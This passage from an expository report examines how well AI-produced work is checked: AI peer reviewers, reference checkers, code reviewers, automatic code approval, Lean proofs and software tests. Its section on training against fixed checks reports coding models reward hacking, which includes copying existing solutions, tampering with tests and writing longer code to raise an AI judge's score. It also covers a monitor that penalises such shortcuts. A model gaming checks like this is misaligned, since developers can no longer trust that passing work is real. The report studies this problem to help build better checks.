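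Each model tested could return up to ten suspicious excerpts, ranked by importance. GPT-5 did best, but its excerpts included the error in only 39.1% of papers, and its top three included it in 19.2%. Since a strong model had already missed all of these errors once, the scores probably understate how many ordinary errors the models would catch. Xi and colleagues did not count false alarms. An excerpt that did not contain the error could have been the model's mistake or could have shown a real fault in the original paper.

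AI reviewers scored much higher in later tests. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, planted errors in papers from eight fields, from econometrics to genomics. They tested OpenAIReview, an open-source tool not connected with the company OpenAI. It reads a paper passage by passage while keeping a running summary of the paper's definitions and claims. GPT-5.5 caught 71.6% of the errors when used in OpenAIReview, and 59.8% when it read the whole paper in response to a single prompt.

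Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The first set was too easy to show differences between the models, so Litvak made a harder one, partly by deleting necessary information. In June 2026, GPT-5.5 caught 71 of these errors. All the systems together caught 93, and the seven they missed were omissions. For example, Litvak had removed one paper's statement that the researchers had reported all their measures. AI judges had the same weakness with medical notes, as described earlier.

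Pooling several reviewers looks less attractive given how many comments someone would have to read. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, or about 51 per paper. The 11 systems on Litvak's leaderboard made 3,641 in total, including duplicates. Nobody checked how many of the comments unrelated to the planted errors were right.

The highest score comes from *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026), which planted errors in studies that evaluate government policies. In July 2026, Codex 5.6 Sol caught 99% of the errors in papers with one planted error each. The best models in February 2026 had caught about five in six, and the first reasoning models, about 18 months earlier, had caught around 30%. This is good evidence of rapid progress on one fixed test. None of the other tests described here included Codex 5.6 Sol, so it is unclear how it would do on Litvak's omissions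 or the errors in FLAWS.

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) measured both the errors that AI reviewers caught and their false alarms. The researchers planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. They also gave each reviewer an unaltered copy of every paper. The errors ranged from typos to contradictions between the abstract and the results. One of the 12 reviewers was the researchers' own system, Skepthical, which combines several models, programs that check calculations, and a step that opens cited papers.

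| Test | Papers | Best catch rate | System | Published | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Xi and colleagues** | Machine learning | 39.1% | GPT-5 | November 2025 | Not measured |
| **Nguyen and colleagues** | Eight fields | 71.6% | OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 | June 2026 | Users' complaints only |
| **Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott** | Policy evaluation | 99% | Codex 5.6 Sol | September 2026 | Measured for another model |
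| **Litvak** | Psychology | 71% | GPT-5.5 | November 2026 | Not measured |
| **Zubeldia and colleagues** | Astrophysics | 70.6% | Skepthical | November 2026 | 2.8% of flags |
| **Zubeldia and colleagues** | Machine learning | 81.1% | GPT-5.5 | November 2026 | 13% of flags |

These percentages can't be ranked against each other, because each team chose its own errors and set their difficulty. They also can't be used to predict how many errors a reviewer would catch in an ordinary submission, since nobody knows how errors are distributed in real papers.

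Skepthical's low false-alarm figure is based on three clearly false flags out of 106, across 15 papers, and excludes flags that the researchers' adjudication found ambiguous. The adjudication used Skepthical's own mathematics module to check mathematical flags, which may have favoured Skepthical. The leading systems raised the most false alarms in mathematics, where 30% of their flags were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of their flags about general issues.

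The instructions mattered about as much as the model. When Zubeldia and colleagues only asked for a referee report, GPT-5.5 caught 60.5% of the astrophysics errors, Claude Opus 4.7 caught 36.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 11.9%. A long list of things to check raised Gemini's score to 37.3% and raised the score of Claude Code, a coding agent, from 28.8% to 61.0%. Claude Code wrote and ran 21 programs to check the papers when it was given the list, but none when it was given the short request, although it had the same tools. The claim that an AI reviewed a paper therefore means little unless the reader knows which model was used and what it was asked to do.

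### Reviews that ignore broken reasoning

An AI reviewer that can find an error when asked to look for one may still fail to mention it in its review. Dycke and Gurevych (2026) tested this in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, using 133 published papers on AI. They had a model make 391 altered versions in which the findings, conclusions and results were no longer consistent. In one, the claim that a method beat text-only systems and earlier speech models became a claim that it beat "all existing models". Another 540 versions had only harmless changes, such as British spelling instead of American.

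They then compared the reviews of the altered papers with those of the originals, measuring how often each review discussed soundness, how positive it was and what score it gave. None of the automatic reviewers responded significantly more to broken reasoning than to the harmless edits on any of these measures. A simulated reviewer that mentioned each flaw and lowered its score did show a clear difference on all three, so the measures were sensitive enough to detect one.

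The result may not hold for current systems. Dycke and Gurevych tested older models, such as GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, and asked for general reviews. Xi and colleagues cite an earlier study in which models found more flaws when prompted to look for errors. In Nguyen and colleagues' newer test, OpenAIReview caught 68.4% of the planted reasoning errors, compared with 36.8% for a single prompt. Models can find at least some faulty reasoning, but they may not check for it when asked for a general review.

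### AI and human reviewers compared

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) reports that AAAI-26, another large AI conference, ran an AI reviewer on all 22,977 submissions to its main track. Human verdicts vary so much that it is hard to judge whether AI reviews are as good as human ones by comparing their verdicts. In 2014 and 2021, the NeurIPS conference had two committees independently review about a tenth of its submissions. Each time, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

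Kim and colleagues therefore compared individual criticisms. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers published in *Nature* and its sister journals. A criticism counted as fully good if it was correct, significant and backed by enough evidence. GPT-5.2's criticisms met this standard 60.0% of the time, compared with 48.2% for the best-rated human reviewer of each paper. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the best-rated human, but their correct ones were more often significant and well supported.

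Part of the AI's advantage may come from the set-up. The researchers limited each AI reviewer to five criticisms and required it to quote evidence for each one. The human reviewers had no such rules and made 8.8 criticisms on average, so they had more room for minor points. If the AI reviewers had also listed everything they noticed, the average quality of their criticisms might have been lower.

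In this comparison, AI and human reviewers noticed different things. About a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms resembled nothing in the human reviews. An AI reviewer raised 27.1% of the points that a given human reviewer had made, about as many as another human did (25.8%). But by another measure, two AI reviewers shared 21% of their criticisms and two humans only 3%, so a second AI reviewer adds less that is new than a second person does. The scientists also identified 16 recurring weaknesses in the AI reviews, including poor knowledge of a subfield's methods and losing track of material spread over several files. Without a complete list of the papers' errors, the comparison can't show how many either kind of reviewer missed.

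### Real errors in published papers

AI reviewers have also found errors that nobody planted. Bianchi and colleagues ran a checker based on GPT-5 on 2,500 papers from two leading AI conferences and a journal. It looked only for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and figures that don't add up, and a second pass removed doubtful flags. It flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper. One paper gave the size of a dataset as 30 million pairs when it was about 0.3 million. All the papers had passed peer review, so either the reviewers had missed these mistakes or nobody had corrected them.

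The researchers examined all 316 flags in 60 of the papers and confirmed that 263 (83.2%) were real mistakes. About a third of these could affect how a reader understands the paper, and the rest were minor. The checker also caught 60.0% of 90 mistakes that the researchers had planted in their own papers. If both rates applied to all 2,500 papers, an average paper would contain about 6.5 such mistakes (4.66 × 0.832 ÷ 0.60), and the checker would find 3.9 of them. This estimate is rough because planted mistakes may be easier or harder to find than real ones, and all 60 papers had at least one flag marked as potentially serious.

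The study's most quoted figure is that 99.2% of the papers had at least one flagged mistake. *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* (程, 2026) presents this in its headline as 99.2% of top publications having problems. But a flag isn't a confirmed mistake, and a single mislabelled cross-reference is enough to count a paper in the 99.2%.

A more demanding check is to run a paper's experiments again. In July 2026 the company SAI had AI agents try this on all 168 papers chosen for oral presentation at ICML 2026, about 0.7% of submissions. The agents downloaded code and data, ran the experiments and compared the results with each paper's claims. According to 机器之心, they completed 105 reproductions. For 34 papers they reproduced more than 40% of the claims, and for only eight did they reproduce more than 80%. 程 reports the same two counts, but out of the 92 papers that had at least five claims the agents could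 check.

Either way, fewer than one paper in ten passed the 80% mark, but the rest weren't necessarily wrong. Many had missing files or depended on software that no longer worked, and four relied on AI models that had gone offline. An agent can also fail to reproduce a sound result through its own mistakes. Some discrepancies do look like errors in the papers. One paper described a method that trains only 0.77% of a model's parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), but 6.31% of the released model's parameters had been trained.

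Comparing a paper with its code can be more precise than counting failed reproductions. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues made this comparison for 100 randomly chosen papers. Their system, AuditOwl, reported 609 discrepancies in the 87 papers whose code it could retrieve. Eleven machine-learning researchers reviewed 120 of these and judged two incorrect and ten trivial. AuditOwl cites the exact lines of the paper and code for each finding, then tries to refute the finding in a separate pass before anyone sees it. Its false-alarm rate is low, but nobody knows how many discrepancies it missed.

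### Invented references

A reference has much less to check than a paper. It gives the authors, title, year, journal or conference, and often a DOI (a permanent identifier registered for one publication). Some invented references describe papers that don't exist, while others mix true and false details, such as real authors with a made-up title.

To check a reference, a person or program first looks up the DOI. If the DOI leads nowhere, something is wrong, but if it leads to a record, the title and authors still have to match, because a false reference can carry a real paper's DOI. When there is no DOI, the checker searches for the title in databases such as Crossref and compares the other details. If the search finds nothing, the reference may be invented, but databases are incomplete and titles vary, so someone should still look for the paper by hand.

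A language model that judges a reference without looking anything up can only use what it learned in training. It may accept a fake that resembles real papers and reject a real paper that is too obscure or too recent for it to know. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) compared such judgements with database lookups on 2,526 references with 14 kinds of error. The table shows results from the benchmark's largest set, which has 1,119 references.

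| Checker | False references caught (*c*) | Real references flagged (*r*) | Date of run |
|---|---|---|---|
| **DOI lookup only** | 22% | 4% | May 2026 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro, from memory** | 48% | 5% | May 2026 |
| **GPT-5.1, from memory** | 84% | 41% | May 2026 |
| **GPT-5.1 with database searches** | 97% | 48% | May 2026 |
| **Claude Opus 4.7, from memory** | 91% | 15% | September 2026 |
| **Database program, then Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 99% | 4% | September 2026 |

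The DOI lookup caught few false references because it checked only whether the DOI existed. Fewer than half of the real references had a DOI, so a missing one proves little. With access to databases, GPT-5.1 caught more false references but also raised more false alarms, since it tended to flag a reference as soon as one search found nothing. The last checker in the table uses fixed rules to compare each reference with database records and passes only the unclear cases to the language model. Its score is reported as an upper bound because its database program was developed alongside the benchmark's list of error types.

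More than half of the references in this set were false, far more than in a normal paper. At the rates above, Claude Opus 4.7 would wrongly flag about six references in a paper with 40 real ones. Even the best checker would flag one or two, and if its mistakes were independent, it would wrongly flag at least one reference in nearly four in five such papers. Someone therefore has to look at every flag before accusing an author. ICLR used an automated reference checker in 2026 and rejected papers that were confirmed to contain invented references, but it also reported a significant false-positive rate.

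Human reviewers miss invented references too. The company GPTZero found them in 53 of the 4,841 papers that NeurIPS accepted after peer review in 2025. That is about 1% of papers, but the count depends on what qualifies as invented. For example, citing a real paper with the wrong conference could be an ordinary mistake. HALLMARK found that a different checker scored best when such cases were counted differently.

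A reference can also be real but not support the sentence that cites it. Zubeldia and colleagues planted such errors, for example by reversing a cited paper's conclusion. In astrophysics, Skepthical, which always opens the cited paper, caught 46.7% of them, and no other system caught more than 26.7%. Claude Code could have downloaded the papers but never did. In machine learning, several systems caught almost 60% without necessarily opening the sources, apparently because their models already contained more information about that literature. Opening the source therefore seems to help most in fields where the model has less information to draw on.

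### OpenAI's code reviewer

In software, a reviewer reads a proposed change before it joins the main program. OpenAI has trained a version of its coding model, Codex, to do this, and it reviews every change proposed within the company. It can read the whole program and run code, rather than seeing only the changed lines. By October 2025, it was also reviewing more than 100,000 changes a day for outside users, according to *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025).

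OpenAI tuned the reviewer to raise few false alarms and accepted that it would miss more bugs as a result. Trębacz and colleagues argue that developers stop using a tool that is slow or noisy, and a reviewer that nobody reads catches nothing. They want comments that maximise

*P*(right) × saving − cost of checking the comment − *P*(wrong) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a developer needs 5 minutes to check a comment, and a false alarm wastes another 10. If fixing the bug saves an hour, the comment is worth making when the chance that it is right is above 21%. If fixing a small flaw saves only 10 minutes, the chance has to be above 75%. If fixing a serious bug saves 1,500 minutes, a 1% chance is enough. By this calculation, a reviewer should leave out doubtful comments about trivial matters but report even unlikely disasters, unless frequent false alarms would make developers ignore it.

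When a checker instead supplies the scores for training a coding model, OpenAI wants to catch as many mistakes as possible and tolerates false alarms, because no developer has to read them. Trębacz and colleagues keep the two checkers separate, partly because a model trained too heavily on a checker's scores may learn habits such as excessive caution, which would make its code harder to review.

In the main published result, developers changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. This suggests that many comments are useful, but it doesn't measure how many bugs the reviewer missed. Suppose 1,000 changes contain 100 bugs. One reviewer makes 20 comments, and developers act on 12 of them (60%). Another makes 120 comments, and developers act on 54 (45%). If every comment acted on fixed a real bug, the second reviewer caught 54 bugs and the first caught only 12, despite its higher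 rate.

Developers may also act on wrong comments. They often use Codex to make the change, so the same model may both propose a correction and carry it out. People readily defer to AI advice, so a developer's agreement is weak evidence that there was a bug.

OpenAI did measure a catch rate, but only on bugs that an earlier version of the reviewer had found and people had confirmed. Even with a small computing budget, the newer reviewer found a large share of the serious ones. The test couldn't include bugs that both the old reviewer and the developers had overlooked. Such bugs matter because the same underlying model often writes and reviews the code, and it may miss the same bugs in both roles. Developers acted on 46% of comments on changes written entirely by Codex, compared with 53% for changes written by people. Trębacz and colleagues take this as a sign that the reviewer works about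 equally well on both, though these figures also leave out any bugs it missed.

### Meta's automatic approvals

Meta goes further and lets some changes into its software without human review. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, RADAR. Over a year, changes per developer had risen by 51%, mostly because of AI agents, and people were reviewing a shrinking share of changes within a day.

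RADAR first excludes certain kinds of change, such as those to code covered by financial reporting rules. A statistical model then estimates the risk that the change will cause an incident. For changes written by people, only the 5% with the lowest risk normally qualify. For those from automated sources, the limit is usually 20%, or 50% for sources with a good record. A language model then reads the code and must rate its confidence that every part of the change is safe at 8 out of 10 or higher. Changes that fail a check go to a human reviewer. A few mechanical edits, which follow rules that people have already approved, skip the risk score and the language model.

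RADAR has reviewed 535,290 code changes and put 331,720 of them into use. Adams and colleagues report that changes reviewed by RADAR caused failures in live products at one fiftieth of the rate of other changes, and that developers had to undo them a third as often.

RADAR selects changes that were unlikely to cause trouble in the first place, so the comparison doesn't show that it is fifty times better than a human reviewer. An example in the paper shows how large this effect can be. At one setting, the risk score flags the riskiest 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The other 90% of changes would then cause only 40% of the incidents, so their incident rate would be about one thirteenth of the flagged group's, even if the same people reviewed both. RADAR usually accepts a much safer group than that 90%.

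A language model that catches almost nothing could therefore still have a low incident rate. If one in 10,000 eligible changes contains a serious bug, approving all of them would rarely cause an incident. The published rates also cover all the changes that RADAR reviewed, including those it passed on to people, so they don't separately measure incidents from changes merged without human review.

Some evidence supports the policy. Experts examined every incident, and the paper says none "were deemed to have been detected by a human reviewer", which probably means ordinary review would have missed them too. Meta also relaxed one risk limit from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%, and the paper reports no loss of safety. But it gives only overall rates, not separate rates for before and after Meta relaxed the limit, and it reports no statistical test.

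The gain in speed is clearer, although the paper reports that RADAR reduced the median time to finish a change by "over 330%", which is impossible because no time can fall by more than 100%. Presumably human-reviewed changes took several times as long. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that Meta did not assign changes to RADAR at random. To measure what the automatic review contributes, Meta could send a random half of the eligible changes to people and compare the incident rates. Incidents are so rare in this group that even hundreds of thousands of changes might not allow a reliable comparison, so Meta could get a catch rate sooner by planting known bugs in a test copy of the code.

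## What tests and machine-checked proofs can settle

An AI reviewer gives an opinion, and someone still has to find out how often its opinions are right. Mathematics has a firmer kind of check, a program called a proof checker that mechanically checks whether each step of a proof follows, whoever or whatever wrote it. The best-known proof checker is Lean, which AI companies used for several major results in 2026.

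### How a proof checker works

An author writes the definitions, the theorem and the proof in Lean's formal language. For example, one small theorem is that the sum of two even numbers is even. "Even" means "twice some whole number", so if *a* and *b* are even, then *a* = 2*m* and *b* = 2*n* for whole numbers *m* and *n*. Their sum is 2*m* + 2*n*, or 2(*m* + *n*), which is again twice a whole number. Lean accepts this proof because every step applies a definition, a substitution or a law of arithmetic that already has a proof. If the author had claimed that the sum is always a multiple of 4, no series of permitted steps would lead to that conclusion, and Lean would reject the proof.

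Authors seldom write out every elementary step of a proof. Lean comes with large helper programs that search for the steps, and a language model can write whole proofs. Any of these may make mistakes, but the result goes to a small program called the kernel, which only checks elementary steps. To know whether the proof is valid, a reader has to trust only the kernel, and programmers have written independent versions of it that can recheck the same proof.

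Machine checking is useful with AI because, as the mathematician Kevin Buzzard told Fortune (2026), language models tend to fill gaps in a long proof with plausible-sounding filler. A tired expert may read past the filler, and a second language model may find it plausible for the same reasons as the first. The kernel applies fixed rules, so it doesn't miss errors for the reasons the proof's author did.

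A reliable check also makes a low success rate tolerable. According to *Open No More* (2026), a post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow on Computational Complexity, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in October 2026 that solved 372 major open problems. The AI had solved fewer than 10% of the problems OpenAI gave it. Failed attempts use computing time, but when an attempt has a Lean proof, no expert has to spend months finding out whether it failed. Many of the manuscripts had no Lean proof when they came out, so experts still had to check those by reading them.

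One reason is that Lean also rejects correct proofs that skip a step. In his post *Complexity and Lean* (2026), Fortnow describes a short proof about randomised algorithms that needs *n*^*k* ÷ 2^*n* to be less than 1, where *n* is the length of the input. If *k* is 3, this fails for inputs of 2 to 9 bits, so the Lean proof needs a separate argument for them, which people leave out on paper. Another step states that a computer can quickly carry out some simple operations on strings of bits. Fortnow had not mentioned this step in an earlier account because it was "so painfully obviously true", yet it is very complicated to formalise. Such difficulties make a formal proof more work, but not impossible. Soon after Fortnow drafted the post, OpenAI released a Lean proof of a much harder theorem of the same type.

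### What is left to read

Lean confirms that the proof establishes the formal theorem, but someone still has to read that theorem and decide whether it matches what its author announced. For an earlier OpenAI release, this meant reading twelve statements instead of 249 pages, as the company noze points out in *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*. The release also listed the axioms (assumptions Lean accepts without proof) behind each statement. Zvi cautioned in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that Lean proofs did not guarantee that all ten results proved what OpenAI said they did.

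Contradictory assumptions are one way for a statement to go wrong. Suppose a file defines a "core number" as a prime number greater than 2, and a theorem elsewhere states that every even core number ends in 7. The proof goes like this:

1. Let *n* be an even core number. By definition, *n* is prime.
2. Since *n* is even and greater than 2, it is divisible by 2, so *n* is not prime.
3. From step 1, the statement "*n* is prime or *n* ends in 7" is true, because its first half is true.
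4. From step 2, the first half is false, so the second half must be true. Therefore *n* ends in 7.

Every step is valid, and Lean would accept the proof. It would also accept a proof that every even core number ends in 8. Both theorems are true because there are no even core numbers, so neither describes any number. Checking the list of axioms would not reveal the problem, since the contradiction is in the theorem's own assumptions. A reader can guard against this by asking for one example that meets all the assumptions, which nobody could supply here.

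A definition can also differ from the ordinary meaning of its name. Lean defines subtraction on the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) so that 3 minus 5 is 0. A shop could therefore have a valid proof that its stock never falls below zero, even though its program lets customers buy five kettles when only three are left.

### Three results from 2026

The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT. Given *n* true-or-false variables and a list of conditions that each involve three of them, the task is to find out whether any choice of values meets all the conditions. Trying every choice takes 2^*n* attempts. Under the hypothesis, every method needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps for some fixed *c* above zero, so improvements could shrink the exponent only by a constant factor. OpenAI announced a faster method on 26 October, along with a Lean proof.

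The Lean proof immediately settled whether the result was correct. Two days later, in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), Fortnow wrote that he had not verified the proof himself but that it was safe to assume the hypothesis was false. By then Anthropic had released its own paper, and two researchers had posted simpler proofs.

Stefan Szeider of TU Wien had meanwhile read the formal statement and found, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, that it correctly expresses the intended result, with a slightly weaker bound on running time than the paper's. The weaker bound is enough, because any method whose exponent grows more slowly than every fixed fraction of *n* refutes the hypothesis. Szeider also calculated that the new method differs from trying every choice only for puzzles with at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number with 39,457 digits, so the method is useless on any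 real computer. This does not affect whether Lean accepts the proof, since the theorem makes no claim about puzzles of practical size.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the prize problem asks whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning that its speed grows without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that AI agents found a blowup after about 88 hours and that another model took 17 more hours to formalise and check it in Lean. Scientific American wrote that Lean's certificate all but guarantees the proof's correctness. But the theorem is about a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth outside force. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* said that everything else depends on whether such a blowup meets the official formulation of the problem.

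The official problem accepts a proof of any one of four statements, and OpenAI proved the two that allow a force, C and D. But statement C is not the opposite of statement A, which says that flows with no outside force stay smooth forever, so A and C could both have been true. After September, a reader who took the headline to mean that a fluid can blow up with no outside force believed something that nobody had yet proved. The September proof needed the force, because fluid at rest with no force on it stays at rest.

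In November, Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster proved blowup without a force, with heavy use of AI. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) lists that result alongside a similar one for the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity (the fluid's internal friction). This brings the total to four separate theorems.

| | **With a smooth outside force** | **With no outside force** |
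|---|---|---|
| **Euler equations** | Alpöge and Buckmaster, by September | OpenAI, September; Alpöge, Buckmaster and Coiculescu, November |
| **Navier–Stokes equations** | OpenAI, September | Alpöge and Buckmaster, November |

Even specialists for a while confused a result about the forced Euler equations with one about Navier–Stokes. OpenAI had heard rumours of Alpöge and Buckmaster's work and believed that they too had solved Navier–Stokes. It learned that their result was about forced Euler only when it contacted them to offer a joint announcement.

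It took a committee of five physicists to read the statement for Yang–Mills theory, which describes the force that holds atomic nuclei together. The prize problem is to show that the theory exists as a consistent mathematical object and that its lightest particle has a mass above zero (the "mass gap"). OpenAI submitted a Lean proof of the first part, which KITP's *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group* describes as a subproblem of a larger AI result. In early November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) were checking whether the proof's definitions matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics.

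Douglas and colleagues explain in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026) that the formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to establish that the theory OpenAI had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed, so the existence half of the problem now has a proof. The mass gap was still open in late November. The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work its construction relied on, a fault which proof checkers are not designed to detect.

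In both the 3-SAT and Yang–Mills cases, the formal theorem was weaker than a reader might have expected. This affected the conclusion only in the Yang–Mills case, and a reader had to know the subject to see this.

### A correct proof that nobody understands

In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed a declaration against AI companies' use of famous problems as benchmarks. Tao (2026) published it in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The signatories accept that AI can solve major problems. As 정 (2026) reports in *수학 벤치마크하는 AI, 심각하다*, they object that solving problems is only a means to conceptual understanding, and that producing true and false statements ever faster may destroy the conditions in which new ideas develop.

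People can check a proof without understanding it, too. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls spending many hours on a difficult manuscript as a graduate student in 1985, until he felt he had checked every step. His adviser then asked for the intuition behind the proof, and he had none. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Henry Yuen describes a similar experience with an OpenAI proof that extends his own work on quantum games. He guesses that checking the calculations might take an afternoon but would not explain why anyone would have tried this approach or what else it could prove.

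Timothy Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks the medallists' objections will seem weaker over time. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Nguyen argues that standards of understanding have always changed. Mathematicians already accept computer-assisted proofs and a famous classification theorem whose proof covers thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. This is a fair reply to anyone who would refuse a result until a single person understands all of it, but it doesn't show that mathematicians will come to understand a result if nobody works on understanding it. The simpler 3-SAT proofs suggest that people can do that work quickly when they choose to, and knowing that the theorem is true presumably helps.

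Someone who only needs to know whether a theorem is true can often do without the intuition. But the Yang–Mills committee could see that a statement was too weak only because its members understood the theory. If fewer people gain that understanding, fewer will be able to check the part that Lean doesn't check.

### Why software tests are weaker

A test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. Suppose an AI writes a program that calls every year divisible by 4 a leap year, and the tests try 2000, 2023, 2024 and 2026. The program passes all four, but it is wrong about 1900 and 2100. More tests would help, but they can't cover every input. A program that takes two 64-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible inputs, and at a billion tests a second, trying them all would take about 10^22 years.

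Programmers sometimes prove that a program meets a specification, and such a proof can cover every input. But the specification, like a theorem's statement, may not capture what was intended. If it requires only that a sorting program return its items in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. The specification must also require that the output contain the same items as the input. Tests have the same weakness, and they also leave some inputs untried.

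Developers who train coding models depend on large numbers of tests. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes how Alibaba's Qwen group builds them from real repairs to public software. A program takes each repair, restores the faulty version and keeps the tests that came with the fix. The tests must fail on the faulty version and pass on the repaired one. This shows that they can detect that repair, but not that they match the instructions the model receives. Some instructions were only a few words long or referred to private discussions. Some tests checked behaviour unrelated to the task, and others required the output to repeat a spelling mistake from the original repair.

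Such tests can pass a wrong program if none of them covers its fault, and fail a correct one if it lacks the spelling mistake they expect. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) cites several studies that found both errors in software benchmarks, and another that found a gap between passing the tests and doing what the user wanted. False failures can also make a task look harder than it is. In the Qwen Team's data, badly specified tasks were much more common among those that a model never solved.

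If there are no tests, a developer can train a model to judge code without running it. *Aletheia* (Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych, 2026) tested such judges on sets of two to five programs, exactly one of which passed all its tests. The best judge picked the right program 88% of the time when the others failed at least half of their tests, but only 67% of the time when the others passed 70% to 90% of them. Users most need a check on nearly right programs, because their faults are the least likely to show up in casual use.

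### Training against a fixed check

A test can lose its value once a model trains on it. Reinforcement learning makes whatever passes the test more common, including wrong answers. The Qwen Team uses the term "reward hacking" for cases where the model exploits a shortcut, such as copying the original repair from the internet.

A hypothetical example shows how quickly a rare shortcut can spread. Suppose 1% of a model's attempts use a shortcut that always passes the tests without solving the task. The other 99% are honest attempts, of which 30% are right and pass, and 70% are wrong and fail. The tests initially reject almost 99% of wrong attempts. But if each round of training makes each approach more common in proportion to how often it passes, the ratio of shortcut to honest attempts grows by a factor of 3.3 every round, and shortcuts make up 55% of attempts after four rounds.

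| | **Before training** | **After four rounds** |
|---|---|---|
| **Attempts that pass** | 31% | 69% |
| **Attempts that are right** | 30% | 13% |
| **Wrong attempts that the tests reject (*c*)** | 99% | 36% |

The tests haven't changed, but most of the errors are now of the one kind they can't detect. Real training would also improve the honest attempts, which would slow the shortcut's spread.

The Qwen Team had removed some obvious shortcuts, for example by deleting later changes from each project's history, but some attempts in its training data still retrieved an existing solution. These made up 4.3% of the total and passed 72% of the time, compared with 60% overall, so training would favour them. Attempts that tampered with the tests passed less often than average.

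The team then trained a model with a monitor that recorded its commands, file edits and network use, and penalised attempts that matched a list of known shortcuts. An AI reviewer regularly examined new attempts, and any new kind of shortcut it kept finding went on the list. The table gives average results on three software benchmarks. The last column is the sum of the other two.

| | **Passed without a detected shortcut** | **Passed with a detected shortcut** | **All passes** |
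|---|---|---|---|
| **No monitor** | 40.2% | 28.6% | 68.8% |
| **Monitor** | 60.5% | 0.6% | 61.1% |

Anyone who looked only at the tests would have preferred the model trained without the monitor, although about four in ten of its passes involved a shortcut. The improvement from 40.2% to 60.5% is less certain than it looks, because the team used the monitor both to train the model and to score it. If the model learned a shortcut that the monitor didn't recognise, passes that relied on it would count as honest.

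Models can also exploit AI judges. When a judge scored websites from their code and screenshots, models in training learned to raise their scores by writing longer and longer code. The team replaced it with a judge that scores recordings of a browser clicking through the site and filling in its forms, so extra code doesn't help if the site still doesn't work. Models trained with this judge did better on new tasks, and their code stayed about the same length.

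The Qwen Team concludes from such results that no fixed reward stays effective as a model improves, and that developers have to keep rebuilding their checks. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) similarly finds that verifying what an agent did is often a bigger obstacle in training than the agent's ability. The Qwen Team's conclusion is convincing for checks that approximate what a user wants, but it applies less to proof checkers. If a person fixes a sound statement in advance, a model can pass only by proving it, barring a fault in the kernel, no matter how much it is trained. If the model may also choose the statement or its definitions, it can pass by proving something easier, and the example of the even core numbers shows how easy that can be.

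### Which tasks allow a mechanical check

A program can check work only if it has a precise standard to apply and access to the relevant evidence. It cannot check whether a letter is tactful, because nobody can define tact exactly. With a diagnosis, the problem is often the evidence. "The patient has pneumonia" is precise enough, but the program has only the patient's record, which may not show whether the diagnosis is correct. Most work falls somewhere between a proof and a letter, so a program can check part of it.

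| **Output** | **What a program can check** | **What it leaves open** |
|---|---|---|
| **Mathematical proof** | Whether every step follows | Whether the theorem says what its author meant |
| **Software** | Behaviour on chosen inputs, or on all inputs if there is a formal proof | Whether the tests or specification cover what the user wanted |
| **Reference in a paper** | Whether its details match a database record | Whether the source supports the claim |
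| **Summary of accounts** | Whether its figures match the accounts | Whether it leaves out an important figure |
| **Reply to a customer** | Whether the return date is right | Whether the reply answers the complaint |
| **Business strategy** | Whether the arithmetic is right | Whether the strategy will work |

The division can shift when someone finds a way to state part of a task exactly, as the shop does when it computes the return date from the delivery date. But people are tempted to replace the real standard with one that is easy to measure, such as the length of a reply, and a model trained on that substitute will learn to meet it.

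The Qwen Team turned to users' reactions to assess what programs can't check, and considers these reactions the most faithful signal of what people want. It used an AI judge to label 535,737 exchanges between software engineers and a coding assistant. Excluding each conversation's opening request, 20.0% of the engineers' messages were negative about the previous answer, 3.5% were positive and 76.6% were neutral. Engineers usually moved on to the next request when an answer satisfied them, and they would have done the same if it contained an error they hadn't noticed.

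## Combining human and AI checkers

Programs can fully check only a small part of what AI produces. People and AI judges have to check the rest, and both miss errors. If they miss different errors, combining them could work better than relying on either one. Researchers use the term complementarity for cases where a human and an AI together judge more accurately than the better of the two does alone.

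### How much people could add

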